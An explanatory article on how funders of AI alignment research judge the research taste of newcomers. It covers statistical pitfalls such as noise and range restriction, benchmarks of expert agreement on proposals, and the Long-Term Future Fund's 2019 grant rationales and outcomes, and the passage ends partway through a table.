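# How funders judge the research taste of alignment researchers with short track records

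## Research taste and the problem of judging it early

Research taste is the judgment that guides a researcher towards productive questions and approaches. It matters to funders of AI alignment research (the attempt to make AI systems reliably do what people intend) because they often pay for work before they can see any of it. An applicant may have finished a degree last year, spent three months in a fellowship, and now want a salary to pursue a question of their own. To judge whether this person picks good questions, the funder has only a reference letter, some forum posts, a test result and perhaps a paper with six authors.

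The term "research taste" has a narrow and a wide sense. Chris Olah, who studies the insides of neural networks, uses the narrow sense in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), where taste is roughly the ability to choose good problems. *Research Taste*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum where alignment researchers publish and argue, defines it more loosely as an intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry. In the wide sense, taste covers every open-ended decision in a project, such as which oddity in the data to spend a week on, which experiment would separate two explanations, and when to give up. The wide sense suits a funder better, with "problem choice" referring to the part of taste that concerns which question to work on, as distinct from how well the researcher carries out the work.

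Two imagined researchers illustrate the difference between choosing a good problem and executing well. Ines tests whether a lie detector tuned on language models' lies about geography still works when a model lies about its own plans. Her code is slow, she loses two weeks to a bug, and her write-up covers a single model. But developers who hope to monitor their systems this way need the answer, and either result would be useful. Tomas measures how often five older models refuse a fixed list of harmful requests. His code is clean, his error bars are right and he finishes early. Nobody will do anything differently because of his result, since the five models are about to go out of use. Ines chose the better problem, even though Tomas would beat her on a coding test and a supervisor could honestly write him a stronger recommendation. If Ines notices halfway through that the detector fails only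 on short answers, and drops her plan in order to investigate that, she is also using taste, though this isn't problem choice in the strict sense.

### Why the record is short

Researchers get feedback on their execution quickly. A broken script fails in minutes, and the flaws in a badly designed experiment usually show within days. Olah estimates that a real test of an idea often takes months, so a researcher gets feedback on their taste only a few times a year. A funder looking at a two-year career from outside may have only two or three choices of problem to judge taste by, but many small pieces of evidence of competence.

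Long careers are rare in this field anyway. Roughly 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, about twice as many as in 2022, so at least half of them had done so for three years or less. Many enter through short fellowships such as MATS, which pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors and welcomes technical researchers with no machine learning experience. Its January to April 2027 cohort lasts 12 weeks, and some fellows get an extension of six months or more. Fellows and mentors develop the research directions together, according to MATS's *Summer 2026* programme page. A good fellowship project is therefore ambiguous evidence of the fellow's taste, since the mentor may have supplied the question.

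Waiting for a longer track record helps less than funders might hope, because a research direction can look good for years before it looks bad. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* includes an example. A Google DeepMind team reported negative results on practical tasks for sparse autoencoders, a method for breaking a neural network's activity into parts that people can interpret, and gave the method lower priority. A newcomer who had chosen the topic while it was in favour would have seemed to have good taste before then and perhaps poor taste afterwards. Neither judgment would be reliable, since a reasonable choice can turn out badly and one bad outcome is weak evidence of poor taste.

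The obvious shortcut is to ask an experienced researcher. Olah recommends that researchers who want to train their own taste list their ideas, have a respected mentor rate each from 1 to 10, and discuss the disagreements. He says this takes less effort than trying the ideas but gives lower-quality feedback. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) also found that experienced researchers often disagree about which proposals are good. Even when two researchers agree, they may share a mistake if they come from the same circle, because a researcher's taste owes a lot to collaborators and advisers. Christian Szegedy, whom Olah quotes, says that most of his errors came from listening to the criticisms of respected mentors, while most of his best work began as ideas that everybody called useless. Olah sees a lot of truth in that but warns of survivorship bias, since people whose unpopular ideas really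 were useless are seldom quoted.

### Four signals

So funders fall back on signals, things they can observe now and use as substitutes for taste. Four of them recur:

- A mentor or another established researcher vouches for the applicant.
- The applicant has earlier machine learning papers, which show at least that they can bring a project to an end.
- The applicant has a reputation on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, partly visible as karma, the score that readers' votes give to a post or an author.
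- The applicant does a work trial, a task resembling the real work, which the funder grades before deciding. *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, an applicant's account from 2026, describes one that consisted mainly of coming up with hypotheses and deciding which follow-ups to put first.

Any of these signals may reflect an applicant's choice of problems, their execution, or their social visibility, meaning how well known they are to the people who decide, regardless of how good their judgment is. A letter can be warm because the applicant has good ideas or because they debug quickly, and a post can get karma for its argument or because its author is well known. Reading the letter or post more closely will seldom show which explanation is right.

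### Checking a signal against what came later

Funders can check whether a signal tracks research taste by comparing it with a later outcome, such as a mentor's rating or a publication. The result depends a good deal on which outcome they choose. *TastyBench*, which tests the research taste of language models, uses the speed at which a paper gathers citations, but says this is probably a flawed proxy. If well-known people gather citations faster, a signal that measures only visibility will easily pass a citation test, and a funder could mistake it for a signal of taste.

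Researchers usually summarize such a comparison with a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line together. A correlation of 0 means they have no linear relation. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in the outcome that is associated with the signal, so a correlation of 0.5 corresponds to a quarter of the variation, which is a lot for predictions about people.

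Outcome measures are noisy, however, and noise pulls correlations towards zero. Two mentors who watched the same fellow for twelve weeks would not give the same rating. The reliability of a measure is, in effect, the correlation between two independent attempts at it. Ellis (2012), in *A standard for test reliability in group research*, sets out Spearman's formula, in which the observed correlation is the true one times the square root of both reliabilities multiplied together, the signal's and the outcome's. A funder can drop the signal's reliability, because the funder has to decide on the letter or the score as it stands, noise included. That leaves:

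observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the outcome measure)

With a true correlation of 0.5 and a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation is 0.5 × 0.71, or about 0.35. The formula assumes that errors in the outcome are unrelated to the signal. This assumption can fail, for example when a mentor remembers a fellow's glowing letter and rates the fellow generously because of it, which raises the observed correlation.

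Range restriction is the other major source of weak correlations, and it is easier to overlook. Funders see later performance only for the people they funded, who already scored well on whatever the funder used to choose. Suppose that work trial scores correlate 0.5 with later performance among all applicants, and that both have a standard deviation of 1. The score then accounts for 0.25 of the variance in performance, and everything else, from health to luck, accounts for the other 0.75. Now suppose the funder takes only high scorers, which halves the standard deviation of the scores. If scores follow a bell curve, keeping roughly the top quarter does this. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the part the score accounts for drops to a quarter of 0.25, or 0.0625, while the other 0.75 is unchanged. The score now accounts for 0.0625 / 0.8125, or about 0.077, of the total variance,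 and the new correlation is the square root of that, 0.28.

In general, with R for the correlation among all applicants, r for the one among those selected, and u for the spread of scores after selection divided by the spread before:

r = uR / √(1 − R² + u²R²)

Quantargo's *range.correction*, the manual page for a statistics function, gives the inverse formula, which calculates R from r. The formula holds when the relationship is linear, the scatter around the line is even, and selection used that one score.

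Real data behave much like this. *Direct Selection*, a textbook chapter, reports a correlation of 0.66 between SAT and ACT scores among 668 people who took both of these American college admission tests. Among those who scored above 1200 on the SAT, whose spread of SAT scores is about half that of the full group, the correlation is 0.43, close to the 0.41 that the formula gives. *Do GRE scores help predict getting a physics Ph.D.?* (2019) cites an experimental comparison from Sweden in which the correlation between two parts of a driving test fell by more than half when the analysis included only people who had passed the first part. It also describes a psychology programme that ignored the GRE, a standard test for graduate applicants, when admitting students. In that programme, GRE scores correlated 0.55 to 0.70 with performance in courses such as statistics, far above the usual figures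 from programmes that select on the test.

In 1943, the psychologist Cyril Burt called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge a selection exam by how well it ranks the people it let in. McManus, Dewberry and colleagues (2013) quote him in *Construct-level predictive validity of educational attainment and intellectual aptitude tests* and add a thought experiment. If every medical student had the grades AAA, grades could not correlate with anything, but nobody would expect an applicant with EEE to do equally well. They also collected 57 correlations between entry measures and later results across six British cohorts of medical students. The average was 0.171 among entrants and 0.450 after correction. The corrected figure somewhat overstates how useful the tests are in practice, because the correction also removes noise in the entry measures, which no admissions office can do.

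Under the simple formula for correcting range restriction, a correlation of exactly zero among those selected stays zero among all applicants, so a funder can't explain away every disappointing result as range restriction. But real selection weighs several things at once, which complicates the correction. In *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2017) simulated 1,000 applicants whose test scores and school grades were unrelated, and admitted the top fifth by the sum of the two. Among those admitted, test scores and grades correlated at −0.71, because anyone weak on one had to be strong on the other to get in. The test's correlation with later success fell from 0.57 among all applicants to 0.37 among those admitted.

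*Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests* (Small, 2017) extends this point with a simulation in which test scores and research experience each accounted for a quarter of the variance in performance. When the admissions rule added the two together but gave the test double weight, test scores showed no significant correlation with performance among the admitted students, and a clearly negative one in the lower half of that group. The rule had admitted high scorers with little experience, who performed badly. Similarly, if a funder gives references too much weight, they may seem to predict little about how its own grantees perform, while a signal it neglected seems to predict a lot.

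Noise and range restriction also compound. If the correlation is 0.28, as in the worked example, and mentors' ratings of the selected people have a reliability of 0.5, the funder would see a correlation of about 0.20. With fifty people, the 95% interval around 0.20 runs from roughly −0.08 to 0.45, which includes zero. A signal that helped the funder choose people could easily seem useless in the follow-up.

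### Getting picked and doing well

Much of the available evidence concerns who got selected, and the AUC is a more convenient measure for a yes-or-no result like that. It is the chance that a randomly drawn selected person scored higher on the signal than a randomly drawn unselected one. Say two selected people scored 8 and 5, and three unselected people scored 6, 4 and 3. The person with 8 outscored all three unselected people and the person with 5 outscored two, so the selected person scored higher in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A signal with an AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Range restriction lowers the AUC too, when an earlier round has removed the low scorers.

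A high AUC for selection means that a signal predicts whom reviewers pick, which doesn't prove that the signal works. If a panel simply trusted famous names, fame would have an AUC near 1 even if it had nothing to do with problem choice. Judging a signal also requires looking at what the chosen people went on to do. In an analysis of its own data, MATS (2026) found that a coding test predicted admission to its program with an AUC of 0.70 to 0.78 but had a correlation of about zero with mentors' later ratings, although those ratings exist only for people who got in.

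That last limit is the hardest to overcome. *The Academic Backbone*, a study of British doctors' exam results, calls it the most fundamental problem in research on selection: applicants whom a medical school rejects never sit its exams, so nobody can find out how they would have done. The direct remedy would be to admit a random sample of applicants, regardless of score. Short of that, a funder can keep the scores of everyone it rejects, since any correction requires them, and later look up what became of those who found funding elsewhere.

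## How far experienced researchers agree on good proposals

A funder who asks one established researcher about a newcomer's ideas assumes that another would give much the same answer. The closest test of that assumption in AI safety is TASTE, a benchmark that Baig and colleagues released in August 2026 to find out whether language models can judge research proposals. They needed experienced researchers to agree with one another to produce an answer key, and such agreement was hard to find.

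### Building the answer key

The team began with 93 proposals that full-time researchers had pitched to Anthropic's research fellows. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model, inferred questions that might have prompted these proposals, and the team added some questions of its own. One question was what research would help if defences against malicious instructions score well on benchmarks but fail against new attacks in real use. The model then wrote 80 proposals for each question. Several rounds of mostly automatic selection cut these to 135 short proposals, three for each of the 45 questions.

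Ten researchers from MATS and Constellation, an AI safety research centre, then rated the proposals. They had between six months and four years of experience, so some were hardly more senior than the people funders judge. Four of them read each set of three proposals and gave each proposal an overall score from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a typical idea from a language model, a 3 an idea that a research fellow might pitch over lunch, and a 5 an idea worthy of an experienced full-time alignment researcher. They also rated their confidence in each set as weak, medium or strong. This took about 18 minutes per set. The four then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements for about 12 minutes per set, and revised their scores.

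Two people who have just discussed a proposal tend to agree about it, whether or not they have learned anything. So the team compared each researcher's preferences only with those of the other pair, who had not heard the conversation.

For the final benchmark, the team kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence after discussion. The two proposals could come from different questions. This gave 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. After the team capped every proposal at ten appearances, 92 pairs remained.

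### Agreement at each stage

All the figures below leave out ties, so two people choosing at random would agree half the time at every stage.

| Preferences checked against outside researchers | Agreement | Number compared | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion, any confidence | 53% | 328 | 50% |
| After discussion, any confidence | 49% | 285 | 50% |
| Before discussion, strong confidence | 59% | 70 | 50% |
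| After discussion, strong confidence | 68% | 58 | 50% |
| Final set, outside scores drawn separately for each proposal | 77% | 85 | 50% |
| Final set, one outside researcher scored both proposals | 83% | 50 | 50% |

Before discussion, researchers agreed barely more often than chance. Discussion did not raise agreement overall. Agreement was clearly higher only for preferences held with strong confidence, which made up a fifth of the total. The 68% is also imprecise. If the 58 comparisons were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 56% to 80%, and the rise from 59% could easily be due to chance.

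Discussion may have helped researchers more by showing them which verdicts to be sure of than by improving those verdicts. That would fit earlier studies of grant panels. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, an analysis of a European fellowship scheme, reports that those studies found discussion reduced disagreement among panel members without making the final score more reliable.

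The 77% measures agreement on pairs that the team selected because one researcher saw a wide gap between the proposals and felt sure of it. It is not the rate at which safety researchers agree about proposals in general, and a funder choosing between two middling applications can't rely on such a gap. The figure also depends on which pairs the team dropped to meet the cap. When pairs were dropped at random, agreement ranged from 70% to 82%. It was about 70% on the 52 pairs that contained none of the four most frequent proposals. Two of the ten researchers supplied 65 of the 92 labels.

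The 83% comes from a stricter and more common way of counting. Baig and colleagues included only pairs where the same outside researcher had scored both proposals, so that differences in how harshly researchers score could not distort the comparison. Of the 92 pairs, 50 qualified.

The best of the 19 language models tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time. Random guessing would again match 50% of the time, and with 92 pairs the margin of error is about ten points either way.

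### Why the researchers disagreed

The team recorded the discussions and had a language model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal; in 9%, one did not know about relevant earlier work; in 6%, both found the text confusing; and in 5%, it was unclear how well the proposals answered the question. More time and a better-informed reader would presumably settle most of these disagreements.

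The two largest categories are harder to fix. In 23% of cases the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalize. In 21% they weighted importance, tractability and novelty differently. The remaining 19% had other causes. In one discussion, a researcher favoured a proposal to check whether jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training, leave detectable traces, because she thought it was the simplest first step. Her partner found it unoriginal and preferred another. Neither changed their ranking after discussing it.

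Research taste consists largely of expectations and weights like these, so a funder can't treat all disagreement as error. Someone who asked only one of those two researchers would have heard one of two defensible views, and might have mistaken it for a fact about the proposal.

### How many opinions a funder needs

A rate of agreement can be turned into a correlation, which makes it easier to work out how much a second or third opinion would add. If two researchers' scores follow bell curves and correlate at r, they will put a random pair of proposals in the same order with probability

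agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

An agreement of 53% corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.09. This is partly due to range restriction, since the three proposals in a set had all passed the same selection, and almost three quarters of all scores were a 2 or a 3. Reviewers agree somewhat more when the proposals are more varied. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) used 134,991 reviews of grant applications to four Norwegian funders to estimate the reliability of a single review, which was between 0.18 and 0.29 depending on the funder. This means that less than a third of the variation in scores came from differences between the applications.

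One expert's verdict on a newcomer's proposal is therefore a noisy measurement, and a verdict on the newcomer's taste that rests on that proposal must be noisier still, because the proposal is only one sample of what the person might have chosen. Averaging helps at a predictable rate. If a single opinion has reliability r, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k independent opinions:

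reliability of the average = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

When r is 0.2, averaging four opinions gives a reliability of 0.5, but reaching 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability, takes twelve. Real panels show similar results. At the Norwegian funders, with nearly five reviews per application, the average scores had reliabilities of 0.50 to 0.65. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), a study of creative proposals by teams, reliability rose from 0.17 for one rater to 0.44 for the mean of four.

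TASTE is weak evidence against averaging in general. When the team averaged a confident researcher's score with the discussion partner's, agreement with outsiders fell from 59% to 57%, which seems to contradict the formula. But that result is based on 44 comparisons, and the partner may not have been confident.

Choosing better-qualified reviewers doesn't appear to increase agreement. Hand-picked subject experts at the Norwegian funders disagreed with one another slightly more than general panel members did, the opposite of what Hesselberg and colleagues had predicted. Giving each applicant to a different reviewer adds to the problem, because some reviewers score more harshly than others. The four raters in *Too Late to Prune* had average scores ranging from 3.05 to 5.36, so an applicant's score could shift by two points depending on who reviewed them. A funder can avoid this by having the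 same people score everyone, or partly correct for it by subtracting each reviewer's average from their scores.

Referees may also agree more when funders ask them narrower questions. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) collects expert ratings of single objections to arguments, on topics that include AI safety. It argues that people can judge an argument more easily than the conclusion it supports. In one example, four raters scored an objection to a voting system between 0.27 and 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. The example was hand-picked, and raters sometimes revised their scores after discussion, so it can't show how much narrower questions improve agreement. Still, a funder could ask a referee whether an applicant's main experiment would distinguish between two explanations, instead of asking whether the applicant has good taste.

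Disagreement among experts also limits how closely any other signal can match an expert's score. If one expert's score has a reliability of 0.2, then under the noise formula for outcome measures, even a signal that perfectly tracked the experts' shared opinion would correlate with that score at only √0.2, or about 0.45. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) makes the same point about citation counts and language models as stand-ins for reviewers. The limit applies equally to a reference letter, a forum reputation or the taste test in MATS admissions, so a correlation of 0.3 between one of these and a single mentor's opinion may be fairly good.

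### When the experts agree and are wrong

Adding reviewers averages out the errors they make independently, but not the errors they share. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took 45 deliberately difficult pairs of ideas from published papers on language models. They asked five researchers with a relevant background which idea in each pair had performed better on a set of benchmarks. The majority was right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance.

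Individual experts sided with the majority 75.1% of the time. That is only slightly more than chance, because each expert's own vote counts towards the majority, and five people tossing coins would side with their majority 69% of the time. Agreeing also did not make the experts more accurate. The results were at least partly predictable, since a language model that Wen and colleagues trained on earlier papers got 64.4% of the same pairs right. The experts seem to have shared a bias towards mathematical complexity, which often misled them when the more complex idea was the worse one. Forty-five pairs is a small sample, though, and predicting which method will win on a benchmark is a different skill from judging which question is worth answering.

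TASTE has no results to check against, because nobody carried out the proposals. The closest it comes to an outside check is a side experiment in which researchers compared the model's proposals with paraphrased human ones and preferred each about half the time. They were also split about evenly between the model's selected proposals and ones it had written without the elaborate selection process. Either the three kinds of proposal were equally good or the researchers could not tell them apart. Baig and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because raters also agreed with each other about half the time. These raters had no discussion stage and gave no confidence ratings.

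It is also doubtful how much of TASTE concerns problem choice. The 53% and 68% figures come from comparing proposals that answer the same question, so the broad problem was already fixed and the researchers were mostly judging the angle and the approach. The final set tests problem choice better, because 74 of its 92 pairs were drawn from different questions. Agreement was 76% on those pairs and 82% on the pairs that shared a question, but with so few pairs the difference doesn't mean much. Even in the final set, no researcher weighed one problem directly against the other. They scored each proposal within its own set, with instructions to treat the overall score as roughly an average of the research question and the approach. A researcher could therefore prefer a proposal on a dull problem because its experiments were better.

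### What happens when someone does the work

Proposals can also be judged by their results instead of by opinion. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested research ideas about prompting language models this way. Human experts had written some of the ideas and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the others, and reviewers had already scored them from 1 to 10. The study paid 43 researchers to each carry out one idea, assigned at random from a topic the researcher had chosen, and write a four-page paper on it. The researchers spent 103 hours each on average and could adjust the experiments but not the core method. Then 58 reviewers scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

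Before anyone did the work, the model's ideas scored an average of 5.38 overall and the human ideas 4.60. Afterwards, the model's ideas averaged 3.41 and the human ideas 3.97. Scores fell significantly more for the model's ideas, although the human lead at the end could be due to chance. This is a problem for TASTE because all its proposals came from a model. Its raters may have been rewarding qualities that would not last beyond the first month of work.

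For a funder, the relation between the two sets of scores matters more than the averages. The correlation between an idea's overall score before the work and its score afterwards was 0.16 for the 19 human ideas and −0.09 for the model's 24. For the model's ideas, reviewers' early excitement correlated at −0.32 with their excitement about the results. Taken at face value, the ratings of ideas barely predicted which projects would turn out well.

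The samples are too small to take that at face value. With 19 ideas, an observed correlation of 0.16 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6, and noise in both the early and final scores would make a real relationship look weaker. The early scores were noisy. *Navigating Ideation Space* (2026) reanalysed the novelty ratings of 98 ideas from the earlier study and found that two experts came within one point of each other only 49.1% of the time. The finished projects also reflected the skill of whoever carried them out. And because nobody could change the core method, the researchers couldn't turn a failing idea into a better one, as good taste would often suggest.

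The reviewers' comments explain part of the change. When they read only the idea, many assumed that the method would work and judged how interesting that would be. One wrote that a project's value was "entirely dependent on how the experiments turn out". When they saw the results, they looked at whether the method beat simple alternatives, whether the comparisons were fair and what resources the work required. Si and colleagues also found that some of the model's ideas had appealed because they proposed expensive studies with human participants, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring. Leaving those ideas out did not change the main findings.

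*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how efficiently someone picks experiments, without using reviewers' opinions. The benchmark has eight problems in AI development, such as choosing training data for a small language model. The person or model under test only describes experiments and interprets the results, while a separate AI agent writes all the code, so coding skill should matter little. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one high-end processor. If an expert needs all 40 hours to reach a certain score, someone who reaches it in 20 has twice the expert's "experimental taste".

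Twenty-four experts took part, at least two per problem, and the best attempt on each problem became the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The experts' results varied widely, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to tell researchers apart by their results. But with so few people on each problem, luck and skill are hard to separate. The method is also expensive, at an average of $9,123 per human attempt, most of it for the expert's time.

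Jaffe and Sherburn say that TasteVal measures research taste only after someone has settled on a problem. It also normally gives participants a clear score to improve, which alignment researchers seldom have. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, though four problems are too few to rule out chance.

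Several language models have taken both tests, and their results suggest that a model can have one ability without the other. Claude Opus 5 was about as efficient as the best human experts on TasteVal, but on TASTE it picked the proposal that researchers preferred only 51% of the time. It may choose experiments well but problems badly. Its judgment of proposals may also be reasonable but differ from that of the few researchers who supplied most of the labels, which TASTE would count as a mistake.

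## Grants to little-known researchers by the Long-Term Future Fund and others

Experienced researchers often disagree about proposals, and few funders publish the reasons for their decisions. The Long-Term Future Fund is the main exception. Its managers used donations to fund work on the long-term future, and in its last years mostly work on AI risk. The Fund was one of several charitable funds run by EA Funds, which is part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. According to EA Funds, the Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants between 2017 and August 2026, when its managers announced that it would close. The grants totaled just under $35 million, or around $42,000 each on average.

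In its first rounds, the Fund mostly supported established organizations and gave little explanation for its grants. That changed in November 2018 under new managers. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), Nuño Sempere describes their grants as more numerous, more speculative and better explained. Oliver Habryka, the manager who wrote most of the explanations, also worked on LessWrong, the forum where some of the applicants had become known.

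### Reasons for the April 2019 grants

The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) explains its grants in the most detail, covering 21 grants worth $875,150. The fund's managers had picked 23 projects from almost 100 applications, and private donors paid for the two that the fund didn't. The manager who most favored a grant usually wrote its explanation, from their own point of view.

Nine of the 21 grants paid for an individual's research, or for study leading up to it. These grants ranged from $10,000 to $50,000 and totaled $270,000. Five of the recipients worked on technical AI safety, and the other four on subjects such as AI strategy and psychology. The managers gave four main kinds of reason for trusting the recipients, often more than one per grant.

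| Reason the manager gave | Research grants (of nine) |
|---|---|
| A good opinion from someone the managers trusted | 6 |
| Earlier research or public writing that the manager praised | 3 |
| Conversations that taught the manager something about AI safety | 3 |
| Several years in the network of people working on existential risk | 1 |

The three grants that rested on conversations all came from one manager, Alex Zhu. For each, he wrote that the applicant's research directions were promising and that he learned a lot about AI safety whenever they talked. These are the only research grants in the round for which a manager directly praised the direction of the applicant's own research. Conversation is a reasonable way to judge how well applicants choose problems, because the manager can ask why they picked a question and what they decided against. But it gives only one person's opinion, and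 it helps only applicants who already talk to a manager. Zhu disclosed that he had co-founded a company with one of the three applicants.

Zhu also said in advance that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization, would assess the quality of all three grantees' work. None of the other six research grants had this kind of outcome measure. The measure was not fully independent, since a MIRI researcher had recommended one of the three grantees for funding.

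Recommendations were the most common reason for a grant and the hardest for outsiders to interpret. For a $50,000 grant, the managers said an academic they trusted had a positive impression of the applicant. For a $40,000 grant, they cited the applicant's past work and recommendations from several people they trusted. They did not say whether the recommenders in these two cases had praised the applicants' questions or their thoroughness. In another case, the main referee wanted to work with the applicant and had originally asked for money to hire them. Such a referee may know the applicant's work well but also has an interest in the result.

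Habryka recommended one grant almost entirely because the applicant already belonged to the network. He argued that it is easier to find the right place for someone who has already earned trust than to start with an equally skilled outsider, who might need a few years to understand the community and prove trustworthy. He had read only a little of the applicant's research and liked it, but said it was not why he recommended the grant. If the applicant came back in six months, he wanted to read much more and find out how they had chosen their questions.

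Managers can also make smaller grants when they have less evidence about an applicant. Habryka felt least confident about the smallest grant, $10,000 for a period of study, because he had not seen clear evidence about the applicant's judgment. He said the size made him more comfortable with vetting the applicant less thoroughly. But the managers did not closely match the amounts to the evidence. Five of the nine research grants were for exactly $30,000, although the evidence ranged from a public body of work to a few years' acquaintance.

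### Alex Turner's grant

One of those five grants went to Alex Turner, a third-year PhD student who supported himself by teaching and wanted to spend more time on alignment. Turner worked on impact measures, which are meant to stop an AI system from changing the world more than its task requires. With a good impact measure, a machine told to make paperclips would make a few thousand and stop, instead of turning everything within reach into paperclips. Turner's proposal, attainable utility preservation, penalizes a system for changing its ability to achieve goals other than its own.

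Habryka admired how Turner worked. Turner had read many mathematics textbooks, reviewed them on LessWrong, and asked readers early on what he should study. He had started on important sub-problems long before finishing the reading usually recommended as preparation. He wrote clearly, sought criticism early, and soon made original contributions, which led to a collaboration with DeepMind's safety team.

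Habryka was much less impressed by the problem Turner had chosen, impact measures. He thought they were very unlikely to lead to much progress on the core of alignment, and various researchers he had talked to agreed. He asked readers to treat the grant as support for Turner's process rather than his research direction. He also worried that the work might draw attention away from better approaches and bring doubtful philosophical assumptions into the field.

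Habryka relied on people in alignment whose judgment he trusted and who were excited about Turner's work on impact measures. He wrote that without their endorsement he would probably not have recommended the grant, or at least not one this large. He said he deferred to them because he didn't spend enough time on alignment research to put much weight on his own view of the problem.

Habryka therefore based Turner's grant on his own judgment of Turner's working habits and on endorsements of Turner's choice of problems. Those endorsements contradicted Habryka's opinion and that of the other researchers he had consulted. If he had talked only to the sceptics, Turner might have received less or nothing.

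If a few grants produce most of the benefit, an applicant whose idea half the experts love may be a better bet than one whose idea they all find acceptable. But a funder who asks enough experts can find an admirer for almost any proposal. If each expert independently has a 20% chance of being excited about a mediocre proposal, the chance that at least one of five is excited is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. An endorsement is therefore more informative if the funder also records how many experts declined to give one.

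Turner's working habits are better evidence of taste in the wide sense than of skill at choosing problems. Someone who asks for criticism early will probably abandon a bad approach sooner, whatever question they started with. Habryka could see these habits only because Turner had shown them on a public forum, so a student who read the same books but kept their notes private would have lacked this evidence. Habryka also called Turner's path an example for others and hoped to fund more people who followed it, so part of the grant's appeal did not depend on predictions of Turner's own results.

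### The objection that grants followed personal networks

Habryka also posted the explanations on the Effective Altruism Forum, where they drew more than 180 comments. Several readers objected that the Fund favoured people its managers already knew. Habryka had more or less admitted this. He said he often rejected applications with plans that seemed good because he had no time to assess the applicants, and he thought this probably explained why so many grantees had dealt with the managers before. One reader found that understandable but very unfortunate, and wanted a fund for people who neither knew nor lived near a grantmaker.

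Habryka replied that personal acquaintance mattered less than readers thought. Of the 14 grants he had written up, about six went to people he had never dealt with directly. He said it mattered a lot whether someone he trusted knew the applicant, or whether the applicant had shown good judgment in public discussions. He might trust a referee he hardly knew if that person had a public record of good judgment. In one example he gave, a recommendation from the economist Tyler Cowen counted in the applicant's favour, though not heavily, because Habryka didn't know how freely Cowen gave such recommendations. He said it was often very hard to tell how competent applicants were if they had neither connections nor a public record.

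This answers the charge of favouring friends but not the wider complaint, because an applicant with no trusted acquaintances and no public writing was still at a disadvantage, however good their ideas. Both of Habryka's routes to trust require some social visibility, although public writing at least lets a manager judge what the applicant thinks.

Another reader argued that the Fund should not appoint managers who lacked the time to vet strangers. The reader suggested that managers short of time could hide applicants' names and judge only the proposals, or score past achievements in a structured way. Habryka estimated that a proper check on an unknown applicant took at least five extra hours, and often ten, for interviews, references and a closer look at the plan. He expected the average grant made without such checks to do more harm than good. He estimated that the checks would add 250 to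 500 hours to the whole round, or perhaps half that if the managers weeded out weak applications first, on top of the about 80 hours they had already spent. He also feared that the Fund would lose its best judges if it demanded so much time, since most of them had other full-time jobs.

The reader was not persuaded, and thought it reasonable for two people to work full-time for a month to give away nearly $1 million. Another reader proposed spending about 5% of the Fund's money on staff. For this round, that would have been around $46,000, enough to pay for 500 hours at $92 an hour, which is more than two people would work full-time in a month. Finding people with good enough judgment to do the work may have been harder than paying them.

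Judging proposals without names would remove one advantage of being well known, but the Norwegian grant reviews suggest it would leave fund managers with a very noisy signal. A manager who ignored references and past work would need more reviewers to compensate.

The Fund went on using references after 2019. Asya Bergal, a later manager, gave two typical reasons for rejecting an application:

- The project would be good if someone carried it out exceptionally well, but the applicant has no record in the area, and nobody whom Bergal trusts to give a calibrated opinion can vouch for them.
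- The applicant wants to do research on a topic, but their earlier research on similar topics doesn't seem very good.

In the first case Bergal already considers the project worthwhile, so the missing reference would have to vouch for the applicant's ability to carry it out. Habryka was satisfied with how Turner worked but unsure about the problem, so he had used Turner's referees to assess the problem. When a funder says that an applicant had strong references, it therefore helps to know what the funder still doubted when reading them.

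When a physicist asked how the Fund would judge someone with a PhD in another field, however, Bergal replied that she did not expect newcomers to have a record in AI safety. She thought some of the Fund's most valuable grants paid talented people to move into the field. She would look at their academic credentials and references, and check whether their work was impressive by the standards of their own discipline. She also gave a lot of weight to whether the proposal made sense and showed an understanding of the topic, and to her own impression after talking to the applicant. Her bar was lower for these grants because they were a way to test the applicant, and a good result might lead to a career of useful research.

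Of the items on her list, the understanding shown in a proposal is the most closely related to how well an applicant chooses problems. Impressive work in physics shows ability, but it may owe much to a supervisor's choice of question, and good judgment about physics problems may not carry over to alignment.

### How the grantees did

Sempere made the most systematic public attempt to find out what became of these grants. In 2021 he reviewed the grants from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, most of which were from the second, after every grantee had had about two years to produce something. He searched Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum for each grantee, followed up on a few, and judged whether the project had met expectations. He described this as getting 80% of the value of an evaluation for 20% of the time.

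He left out five grants worth $195,000 because of perceived conflicts of interest, and sorted the other 23 as follows.

| Sempere's judgment | Grants | Total funding | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeded expectations | 6 | $178,500 | $29,750 |
| Met expectations | 5 | $147,250 | $29,450 |
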